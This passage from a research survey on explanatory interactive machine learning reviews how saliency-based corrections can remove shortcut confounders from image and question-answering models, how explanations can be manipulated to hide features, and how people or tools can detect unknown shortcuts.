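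Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on the leaf when it classified a disc as healthy, but on the agar when it classified one as infected, even if the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones. This confounder came from the biologists' own procedure, so it could help classify leaves in their laboratory but not in a field.

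A plant biologist examined the predictions and maps and decided that the background is always a wrong reason. The researchers used this rule to make all the masks, marking everything except the leaf in every picture, and retrained the networks with the penalty on the last convolutional layer. The judgement came from a real expert, but the researchers simulated the picture-by-picture corrections.

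After the correction, the hyperspectral network's maps highlighted the leaf, often the spots themselves. There were no test images without the confounder, so the researchers made some by replacing the background with a uniform value, either the average of the background areas or the average of whole images.

| Test pictures | Balanced accuracy before correction | Balanced accuracy after correction |
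|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the background average | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the whole-image average | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did worse on the original pictures because it gave up a clue that works on them. Its gains on the altered pictures are good evidence that it depended less on the agar, but their size is uncertain. Neither uniform background contains information about the disease, yet the uncorrected network scored 81% with one and did no better than guessing with the other. The 81% must have come from the leaf, so the uncorrected network had learned something about the disease. It probably failed with the other background partly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

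*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar problem in chest X-rays with annotations in the corner. It examines an attention head, a component that determines which parts of a picture a transformer combines. Covering the annotation with average grey made the head attend almost eight times as much to the lungs, but also more to the corner, because the grey patch stood out. Filling the area with realistic tissue texture worked better, reducing attention to the corner in 158 of 200 pictures. A similar fill might have given a cleaner test for the sugar beet networks.

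The correction did not fully work on the colour images. Balanced accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and some decisions still relied on the background. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, but none gave acceptable explanations in all five training runs. They point out that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used light outside the visible range, which the colour images lack. A penalty can stop a network from using a shortcut, but the network can replace the shortcut only if the data contain a better feature.

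The same researchers' experiment with horse photographs, in which correction lowered accuracy by five points, is harder to interpret. Its test set had 782 pictures in five classes, and only the horse pictures contained source tags. The researchers reported no result with the tag removed, so the drop could reflect general damage to the network instead of the loss of the tag as a clue. Shao and colleagues' later test with scrambled tags makes the lost clue more plausible.

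### Gender classification

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026), Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues also based their masks on the rule that the background does not matter. They selected 1,830 photographs of single people, half labelled male and half female, and trained a network to tell the two groups apart. Gender classifiers often rely on stereotypical surroundings or objects. A simulated user corrected five pictures at a time, using existing outlines of the person.

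The researchers compared counterexamples, the gradient penalty and a combination of both. The counterexamples had distorted backgrounds, for instance with inverted colours. The program chose pictures for correction either because the network was uncertain about them or because it classified them correctly with more than 90% confidence. The table shows selected results with Grad-CAM explanations.

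| Correction | Pictures chosen | Share of saliency on background | Accuracy | Women's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.74 | 74.6% | 53.8% |
| One counterexample per picture | Uncertain | 0.70 | 75.4% | 52.8% |
| Five counterexamples per picture | Uncertain | 0.82 | 71.2% | 48.7% |
| Five counterexamples per picture | Confident | 0.58 | 66.1% | 52.0% |
| Gradient penalty | Confident | 0.67 | 71.1% | 52.6% |
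| Penalty and one counterexample | Confident | 0.51 | 73.3% | 52.9% |

Correction usually moved the explanation towards the person, and correcting pictures the model was confident about generally worked better than correcting those it was uncertain about. This fits the objection that active learning tends to pass over shortcuts.

Accuracy fell in 20 of the 22 corrected versions. The largest improvement was less than one percentage point, or about two of the 257 test pictures. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so stereotypical backgrounds may still have been useful for classifying them. The lower accuracy therefore does not show that the corrected networks would do worse elsewhere, though no test with changed surroundings shows that they would do better.

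Satriani and colleagues also report that errors were divided more fairly between women and men, but their figures support this only weakly. With five counterexamples for confident pictures, women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%, but the network made more errors on both groups. Misclassified men rose from about 12% to 16% of all test pictures, and misclassified women from 14% to 18%. The version with the smallest difference between the groups also had the explanations that lay most on the background. The masks could not address clothing, one of the most obvious stereotypes in such pictures, because a person's outline includes it.

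### Masks drawn by physicians

Some medical datasets include regions that specialists have marked, so corrections can be made without a simulated user. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) used 15,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. One X-ray can show several abnormalities in different places, so the method computes a separate Grad-CAM map for each and compares it only with that abnormality's boxes. The penalty is the share of the strongest saliency that falls outside those boxes. The map does not have to fill a box, because a box around a lesion also contains healthy tissue.

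In a convolutional network, the share of saliency inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625. Even a tenth of the full penalty strength raised it to 0.553. F1 hardly changed, from 0.690 to 0.692. The share also rose strongly in three transformers, while F1 rose in two and fell in one. Each result comes from a single training run.

These figures show that a penalty can change explanations substantially with little loss of accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that it removes shortcuts. The study used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to evaluate them, and Friedrich and colleagues found that penalties look best when the same method does both. The study did not identify a particular confounder or use images from another source. In one transformer, the map for an enlarged heart still extended onto the blank border around the X-ray, although the penalty covered that area. The radiologists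 had also drawn their boxes to record abnormalities, without seeing any model's explanation.

In *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025), physicians did respond to a model's explanations. The system shows them Grad-CAM maps, ranks the images most likely to need attention, and lets them outline the correct region. It then retrains the network to match the outlines. The confounders are natural, because some conditions often occur together and a network can mistake the signs of one for those of another.

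Physicians outlined the relevant regions in 100 chest X-rays chosen for pleural thickening, a rare finding that the network often got wrong. The researchers then retrained the network on these X-rays with and without the outlines. They scored how well it ranked X-rays with the finding above those without it, with 0.5 being chance. The score stayed at 0.613 without the outlines and rose to 0.675 with them, so the gain came from the outlines and not from further training alone. The network still performed poorly, since only 16% of the X-rays in which it reported pleural thickening had it. The experiment also did not separately examine X-rays without the conditions that usually accompany pleural thickening, so it doesn't show whether the network had stopped relying on those conditions.

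Shi and colleagues then had six ear specialists, each paired with an engineer, use the system on a set of 3,084 endoscope pictures. Over three to five rounds, each specialist made 18 to 49 corrections, which took about 22 seconds each. Several specialists saw the heat maps move towards the right places, and one specialist's maps came to cover a strand of hair in the ear. Two engineers noted that the accuracy measures had changed only slightly, which they put down to the small number of corrections.

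## Does a better explanation mean a better model?

Correcting a model through its explanation assumes that the explanation describes what the model uses. If it does, a model whose explanation leaves out the confounder should no longer depend on that confounder, and should keep working when it changes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes explanation penalties in these terms, with saliency scores as proxies for each feature's importance to the model.

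Experiments have shown that inferring a better model from a better explanation can fail in several ways. The marked region might not contain the problem, the improvement might have nothing to do with what the user marked, or the model might change its explanation but keep using the confounder.

### Better heat maps without better predictions

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether networks that work well on new data also have explanations that highlight the right parts of the image. In two chest X-ray tasks, they linked each disease to an irrelevant property of the images in the training data, then reversed the link in the validation and test data.

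In the first task, detecting an enlarged heart, the images came from two collections. One supplied 90% of the training images with the condition and 10% of the test images with it. The collections' images differ at the edges, so the mask was a circle that excluded the edges. In the second task, detecting pneumonia, the irrelevant property was whether the X-rays entered the patient from the front or the back. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

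The researchers compared the input-gradient penalty with four other methods that use the masks. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. Another method trains only on images in which the pixels outside the relevant region are shuffled. ActDiff pairs each image with a shuffled copy and penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the two. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these representations apart, and trains the first network to prevent it from doing so.

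The table gives averages over ten runs. The ranking score is the one used in the 1990s pneumonia study, and a score of 0.5 is what chance would give. Overlap is the area shared by the most salient pixels and the relevant region, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Training method | Heart: ranking score | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: ranking score | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
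| No correction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

On the heart task, training on shuffled images gave the best predictions, but its heat maps were no better than the uncorrected network's. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff gave the best predictions with slightly worse heat maps, while GradMask had the best heat maps but predicted no better than guessing. Overlap and ranking score rose together on an artificial dataset, where the confounder was a small box in a corner, but Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship on the X-rays.

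This is probably because a mask specifies only which part of the image the network should use. The direction of the X-rays changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders, so a network can detect the confounder from inside the box and still produce a heat map that looks right.

Two details in the paper's appendix complicate the comparison. In both tasks, the search for good settings chose the lowest strength allowed for the input-gradient penalty, 0.0001, so the poor results are weak evidence against that penalty. ActDiff reached 0.71 on the pneumonia task with its strength set to about a trillionth. The researchers suspect that even a tiny ActDiff penalty has a strong effect on these images. But the ActDiff network also learned in steps almost 600 times smaller than the uncorrected network's, which may explain some of the gain.

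### Gains that did not come from the corrections

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the human data had caused HINT's gain of about seven points in answering questions about pictures. They retrained a question-answering system with HINT and with SCR, a related method that penalises the system when an irrelevant region influences the correct answer more than the relevant ones do. As controls, they replaced the human importance scores with their opposites or with random numbers.

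| Regions marked as important | Test accuracy, HINT | Test accuracy, SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected system) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Regions people found relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Regions people found irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, changed on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the four kinds of marks were not statistically significant, and systems trained on different marks were right or wrong on the same questions at least 89% of the time.

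HINT with human marks raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41% to 65%, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions about numbers, which depend most on looking in the right place. It also lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84% to 74%. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training data, but less common in the test data. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods disrupted what the system had learned about common answers, which helps when those answers change. They then tried a penalty that uses no marks and pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero. It reached 48.9% accuracy when applied to 1% of the training questions.

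HINT located relevant regions slightly better when trained on human marks than when trained on other marks, but it was no more accurate. Even with human marks, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of its correct answers. In image classification, Friedrich and colleagues' arbitrary masks worked almost as well as correct ones for one penalty, which points to the same problem.

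### Keeping a feature while hiding it

A model can also satisfy an explanation penalty while still using the feature. Suppose a decoy *x* is always either 1 or −1. One model's score is 2*x*, and another's is 2 tanh(5*x*), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends.

| | Score 2*x* | Score 2 tanh(5*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first class when *x* = 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
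| Probability of the first class when *x* = −1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Squared gradient of the score at either value | 4 | 0.000003 |

Both models depend on the decoy equally, but the second model's input gradient is close to zero on every example it will ever be given. Training with an input-gradient penalty could therefore turn the first model into the second instead of removing its dependence on the decoy.

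A network can keep relying on a feature even after it has been trained so that an explainer no longer highlights that feature strongly. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) trained networks to predict a person's sex from a record of personal details. A network with sex among its inputs scored 100%, and one without it scored 75%. The paper then trained networks that had sex as an input, but with a penalty on how strongly a given explainer highlighted it. The explainers no longer highlighted sex strongly, yet the networks scored above 98%, far more than the 75% reached without that input.

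Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, used a penalty much like Ross and colleagues' to hide sensitive features. They took trained networks and penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to one feature, such as gender. Although the penalty used only this gradient, it lowered the feature's rank under six explainers, including LIME. On census records, the number of people for whom LIME ranked gender among the top five features fell from about 4,000 to 29. Test accuracy fell by about three percentage points. The altered networks were still more accurate than networks trained with the feature held constant. This suggests that they had kept using it, though the evidence is less direct than the 98% result.

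Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why a model's explanations can change while its outputs on realistic data stay the same. Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Training determines a model's outputs on that part, but not how they change in directions leading away from it. Many explanations depend mostly on those directions. The researchers prove that for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on all realistic data and almost any gradient explanation one might choose. The average squared error between the chosen explanation and the one obtained is at most *d*/*D*, where *D* is the number of input values and *d* is the number of directions in which the data vary.

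Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. The bank adds taxes as a feature, and everyone pays 40% of their income in tax. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is then always zero, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the explanation appears purely financial. Anders and colleagues also altered neural networks so that the saliency maps for pictures, including ones of clothing, showed the number 42, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

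Anders and colleagues used a training loss with the same two parts as an explanation penalty. One term preserves the predictions and the other pulls the explanation towards a target. They wanted to keep the model's original behaviour, while a person correcting a model wants to change it. But when a shortcut fits all the labels, neither term requires the model to stop using it.

Better explanations can close part of this gap. Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. For the altered bank model, the corrected explanation assigns 0.9 to gender, 0.09 to income and 0.03 to taxes, which exposes the discrimination again. The correction takes a lot of computation for complex images. Estimating those directions for one collection of small photographs took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

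*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* changes the penalty instead. It penalises the largest gradient within some distance of each training example, not only the gradient at the example itself. The S-shaped model has a slope of 10 at *x* = 0, so a search that reaches *x* = 0 will find it. No smooth model can keep its slope near zero everywhere, because a score that changes by 4 over a distance of 2 must have a slope of at least 2 somewhere in between. Finding the largest gradient exactly is intractable, so the method approximates it. Across its tests, the paper reports 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods.

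### When a correction adds information

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, offer a framework that helps explain both the failures and the successes. Training looks for the weights *θ* that are most probable given the inputs *X* and labels *Y*:

p(*θ* | *X*, *Y*) ∝ p(*Y* | *X*, *θ*) p(*θ*)

The first factor on the right measures how well the weights fit the labels. The second, the prior, expresses which weights are preferable for other reasons. Explanations can enter as extra inputs, as extra targets for the model to predict, or through the prior. An explanation penalty belongs to the prior, because the negative logarithm of the product is a label loss plus a penalty that comes from the prior.

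A correction therefore carries information that labels lack when several models fit the labels equally well and the person knows which of them is right, as with the logistic models with weights (2, 2) and (4, 0). *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses the case where nobody has identified the shortcut and the penalty applies to every feature not already known to be valid. If a shortcut and a valid feature always agree in the training data, an L1 penalty may put all the weight on the shortcut, and an L2 penalty shrinks the valid feature's weight too.

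Translating the correction into mathematics, a step that Hase and Bansal call interpretation, can also change its meaning. A user who strikes out "Posting" means that the word should make no difference to the model's output. The input-gradient penalty only encourages a small slope at the training examples. The S-shaped model has a small slope there, but the word still affects its output.

Explanations may not always give a model useful new information. Hase and Bansal built an artificial language task in which different inputs followed different rules. A language model that could look up explanations of earlier examples scored over 95%, compared with less than 65% without them. But the same approach brought no improvement on three existing datasets with explanations written by people. They raise the possibility that a large language model already has, or can infer, the information in the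 explanations.

### Evidence that corrections can work

Shrestha and colleagues' result does not hold for every method. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained a question-answering system to do four things: answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, be uncertain when given only irrelevant regions, have small gradients for irrelevant regions, and match people's importance scores. They repeated the random control on three datasets. The table shows accuracy on test questions with shifted answer frequencies.

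| Training method | CLEVR-XAI (artificial scenes) | GQA (photographs) | VQA-HAT (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS, human marks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

The gain here depends on which marks are used, since training with random marks produced a worse system than training on labels alone. Part of the gain comes from training on altered inputs, but matching people's importance scores by itself also raised accuracy on the artificial scenes by 4.8 points.

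However, the VisFIS explanations on those scenes agreed less with people's explanations than the uncorrected system's did (a rank correlation of 0.23 versus 0.29). Ying and colleagues found that agreement with people was associated with correct answers only when the explanation was faithful. They tested faithfulness by keeping or removing the highlighted regions. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer was about 90% when agreement was highest and 12.5% when it was lowest. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement made almost no difference.

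Faulty training data may also have hidden some of the benefit. These systems receive a list of detected objects instead of the picture. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that the list contained everything needed to answer the question for only 30% of the training questions. If the detector has missed the cow, marking its location teaches the system to rely on some other object. With the usual data, HINT lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 54.8% on shifted test questions for which the list was complete. When Reich and Schultz supplied the missing objects during training, HINT raised accuracy from 62.5% to 64.2%, and VisFIS raised it to 68.8%. Most projects could not repair their data this way, because doing so requires a full description of every scene.

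Friedrich and colleagues found that penalties also lowered wrong-reason scores under other explainers. This is further evidence for the penalties, but it is weaker than it seems, because Dimanov and colleagues' concealment passed the same kind of test.

### Four checks on a corrected model

Tests of behaviour can separate a corrected model from a model with a corrected picture. More pictures cannot do so reliably. Each of the following checks covers a weakness in the others:

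- Shifted test data: the developer tests the model where the confounder no longer goes with the label. The validation data need a shift too. When Viviano and colleagues gave the validation data the same bias as the training data, GradMask scored 0.92 on validation and 0.37 on the pneumonia test, just like the uncorrected network. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy as well, since a large drop suggests that the method only disrupted old habits. One shift may also leave other shortcuts intact, as *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) points out about tests that change only the answer frequencies.
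- Interventions on the feature: the developer changes the confounder, keeps everything else the same and sees whether the prediction changes. This exposes both the S-shaped model and the bank's. The altered input has to look realistic, and passing does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. Ying and colleagues measured how systems responded to added or removed regions, and these measures predicted accuracy on shifted data no better than ordinary accuracy did.
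- A second explainer: if it still highlights the confounder, the correction is suspect. If it does not, little follows. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that training a network to have meaningless input gradients also made its Grad-CAM maps uninterpretable, with no loss of accuracy. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), cites a proof that an unfair model can pass an audit based on such explanations even when its predictions are public.
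- Random masks: the developer repeats the training with meaningless corrections to see whether accuracy rises as much. HINT failed this check and VisFIS passed it. The check identifies the source of an improvement, but a model that passes may still use the confounder.

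## Can people find a shortcut that nobody has told them about?

In most tests of correction methods, the researchers know the confounder in advance, and a simulated user marks it in every picture. In practice, somebody has to notice it first. Friedrich and colleagues noticed the dark corners in the skin-lesion photographs only by chance, while checking a correction for the coloured patches.

### Explanations without a warning

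In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in a training set on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network could sort the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, and its saliency maps highlighted the backgrounds. The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and saliency maps, and rated whether they would recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

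With three kinds of saliency map, testers gave median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 to a network that relied on the background, and 4, 4 and 3 to a sound one. Most said that the faulty network's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. They more firmly rejected networks with other faults, such as accidentally reset weights, mainly because those networks made visibly wrong predictions, which a network that relies on a shortcut usually doesn't.

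A background is fairly easy to notice because it fills much of the picture. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case. In their example, an engineer receives a network that diagnoses knee arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray, and she knows nothing about the tag. They asked whether post hoc explanations, which a program computes from a finished model, would reveal the problem.

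Researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to pictures from other classes changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. They counted a network as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

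The researchers tested three types of explanation, and each depends on the user already suspecting the signal:

- Saliency maps can highlight the tag only in a picture that has one.
- Concept activation measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept for which the user supplies example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. Scores for the parts of the hand that radiologists inspect did not reveal any of the three signals.
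- Training point ranking lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. It brings up tagged pictures if the user asks about a tagged picture.

For saliency maps, the researchers used a measure of visual similarity. They consider scores of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the range of scores across four kinds of saliency map for the hand X-rays.

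| Maps compared | Desirable result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a picture with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of pictures without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of pictures with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row shows that saliency maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible tag but not about a blur. The second row matches the engineer's situation, because she has only pictures without the signal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. Their figures for the tag support this less clearly than they suggest. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two networks' maps did look different. But maps from two sound networks might also differ, and the engineer has no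 sound network to compare with.

The maps also produced false alarms. On the dog photographs with tags, the maps' similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty network and from 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound network, although the sound network ignored the tag. A person who saw the sound network's maps might well try to correct a fault that it did not have.

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, and the researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

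| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty network. Saliency maps and concept scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but a rating of 3 is unlikely to stop a company from using a model. Influential training pictures lowered the rating of the sound network just as much. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rated the faulty network below the midpoint.

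*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective for unknown signals. It proposes a way to compare all types of explainer on this task. But even if an explainer's output differs between faulty and sound models, a person with only one model still has to recognise that something is wrong.

### When the machine chooses the examples

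A person who reviews predictions one at a time may never see the confounder. If a tag appears in 1% of pictures, someone who looks at 50 random pictures has a 60% chance of missing it. Active learning can make a miss more likely, since it tends not to select examples that contain the shortcut.

*Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) describes a related problem. A model has no sign that its confident mistakes are mistakes, so it cannot deliberately select them, and the examples and explanations it shows leave them out. The user then gets too favourable an impression of the model, which the paper calls narrative bias.

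They illustrate this with 941 blue points and 100 red ones, where the red points form 25 small clusters. An active learner that had found some of the red clusters kept querying points near them. After 140 queries, it had still not found the others. Better local explanations would not have helped, since they would have explained only the points the learner selected.

### Showing the whole model at once

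The paper's solution is explanatory guided learning, in which the person chooses the examples and the program summarises its own behaviour. After each round of training, the program approximates the classifier with a small set of rules, balancing agreement with the classifier against simplicity. It shows each rule with the examples the rule covers. The person looks for a wrong rule or prediction and supplies an example that contradicts it, which the program adds to the training data.

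One rule predicts death for any hepatitis patient aged 39 to 48 whose level of a certain liver enzyme is above 73. A doctor could judge this rule quickly, and the experiments usually needed only 5 to 30 rules. People found the asthma rule in the pneumonia project in much the same way, as a readable statement about all patients with asthma.

A summary also leaves things out. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that a suitable teacher who sees only the summaries can still teach a classifier with an error of at most 2*ρ*, where *ρ* is the largest possible disagreement between a classifier and its summary. The bound includes *ρ* twice because the learned classifier and the correct classifier can each differ from their summaries by that much. If *ρ* is 5%, the guarantee permits an error of 10%, so a confounder that affects 1% of cases could easily go unnoticed.

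The researchers tested the method with simulated users who knew the correct labels and looked for mistakes under the least accurate rule. On the red and blue points, the classifier's F1 averaged 0.70 over 100 rounds, compared with 0.55 for the better of two active learners. The method was best or tied for best on eight of 15 real datasets, and on seven after the researchers planted clusters of serious, confident mistakes in them. The planted mistakes therefore did not give the method the clear advantage expected from the argument.

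The paper also reports much lower narrative bias, measured as F1 on the selected examples minus F1 on the test data. This result follows largely from the set-up. The simulated user selects mistakes whenever there are any, so F1 on the selected examples is close to zero and the bias must be negative. For some other methods, the table lists biases above 10, which is impossible for a difference between two F1 scores.

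These experiments concern wrong predictions, but a model that relies on a confounder often predicts correctly. An expert might recognise a bad rule that fits every available example, but would have to invent a counterexample to correct it. Reading the rules also takes more effort than judging one prediction, and Popordanoska and colleagues suggest using the summaries only occasionally, between rounds of ordinary XIL.

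### Grouping the heat maps

For pictures, a short list of rules is harder to produce. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, instead group the saliency maps for a whole dataset, so that a person can review a few groups instead of thousands of maps. Their method, SpRAy, has four steps:

1. The program computes a relevance map for every picture of a class.
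2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size.
3. It links each map to similar ones and finds groups with strong links among their members.
4. It checks how clearly the groups separate and presents the distinct ones to a person, who decides whether each reflects a valid reason.

SpRAy sorted the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC into four groups by what an older kind of image classifier relied on. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

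Finding the aeroplane shortcut was more impressive than finding the tag, which the researchers already knew about from individual heat maps. A neural network needed square pictures, so the program that prepared them filled the extra space by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as evidence. Nobody had planted or suspected this shortcut, and the researchers had missed it when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. SpRAy revealed an unusual group of heat maps, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

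The reviewer still has to know which classes to examine. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy with a score for how clearly the groups in each class separate, so the reviewer can start with the most suspicious classes. But a valid difference, such as horses with and without riders, can also produce separate groups.

Grouping works best when the confounder is common and appears in a consistent place. Delzer and Bender demonstrated grouping on handwritten zeros, half of which were red, but had poor results when the exceptions were rare. Grouping also depends on the maps, so a blur that they fail to highlight will not form a recognisable group.

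### Removing objects and counting the changes

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) search for shortcuts without saliency maps, because the maps can miss them. Their example is a network that detects tennis rackets. In one picture, the network no longer detects the racket when a grey box covers the player, and it reports a racket when only the player remains, even though the saliency map seems to show that it doesn't rely on the player.

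SPIRE uses photographs in which people have outlined every object. For each pair of objects, it takes the pictures that contain both, covers one object and counts how often the prediction for the other changes. For example, covering the people changed the tennis racket prediction in 63% of pictures. A person then decides whether each strong pattern is spurious.

The researchers applied SPIRE to COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. About 2,700 pairs of objects appeared together in at least 25 training pictures, and 29 of these pairs exceeded a 40% threshold. The median change over all pairs was 7.7%, so grey boxes alone do not explain the high values. As further support, the network detected 87% of tennis rackets in ordinary pictures with people but only 41% in those without.

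Some of the 29 patterns would have been hard to guess from the data. The network relied on the presence of people to detect toothbrushes, although the two appeared together no more often than chance would predict. In a separate experiment, networks largely ignored a strong correlation in five of 13 pairs. Searching the training data for correlations would therefore have missed some shortcuts and flagged correlations that the networks barely used.

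SPIRE also repairs the shortcuts it finds. Suppose 90 training pictures contain a racket and a person, 10 only a racket, 10 only a person, and 90 neither. SPIRE adds 80 altered pictures to each of the two small groups, so that all four have 90 and the presence of a person no longer predicts whether there is a racket. Half of the pictures with a grey box contain a racket, so the box does not become a new confounder.

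The repair had a modest effect on COCO, where such exact balance is impractical. The average detection score rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on a balanced mix of pictures and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original mix. The balanced score rose much more, from 48.9 to 83.2, for a network that relied on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets.

SPIRE gives direct evidence that a feature matters, but it can only test features that someone has labelled. The outlines in COCO cover objects such as people and sheep, not source tags, padding or blur. The 40% threshold also excludes weaker shortcuts, and Plumb and colleagues do not estimate how many the search missed.

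### Asking another model to look

Vision-language models, which can describe pictures in words, could do part of the search for people. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) uses one to compare an image classifier's explanation for each picture with people's description of what should matter for the class, and then produces a correction for that picture. People describe each class once and do not have to guess the confounder or label the pictures that contain it.

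To save computation, the method checks only the training pictures on which the classifier is most confident, because it assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than valid features. Active learning usually does the opposite and selects the examples on which the model is least confident. The method could miss a shortcut that the classifier uses only in difficult pictures, and many of the confident predictions it checks will rest on valid features.

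*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) includes a prompt that warns a vision-language model about misleading features, asks it to describe them, and tells it to answer without using them. The model may name a feature that has no influence on its answer. Researchers could check this by covering or changing the feature, as SPIRE does. To measure how many shortcuts the model misses, they would also have to plant some without telling it.

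## What if the wrong reason is a concept and not a region or a word?

A heat map can highlight the right object even when the model uses the wrong property of it. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, show this with coloured MNIST digits like those used to test CDEP, whose colours reveal the label only in the training pictures. A simple convolutional network scored 100% in training and 23% on the test. When it mistook a zero in the nines' colour for a nine, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero, which left a person nothing to mark as wrong. Penalising single pixels, as CDEP did, suits only this kind of confounder. Letting people correct concepts, such as colour, is a more general solution.

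### Rules about objects and attributes

Stammer and colleagues built a model with two parts. The first turns a picture into a table with a row for each object and columns for attributes such as size, shape, material and colour. Each entry is a number between 0 and 1 that shows, for instance, how likely the object is to be grey. The second part predicts the class from this table alone.

To explain a prediction, the program scores every table entry with a method called integrated gradients. It multiplies the entry by the average gradient of the class score along a straight path from an all-zero table to the actual one. This average would expose the S-shaped model whose gradient is almost zero at every training example, because the model's score still rises by 2 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1.

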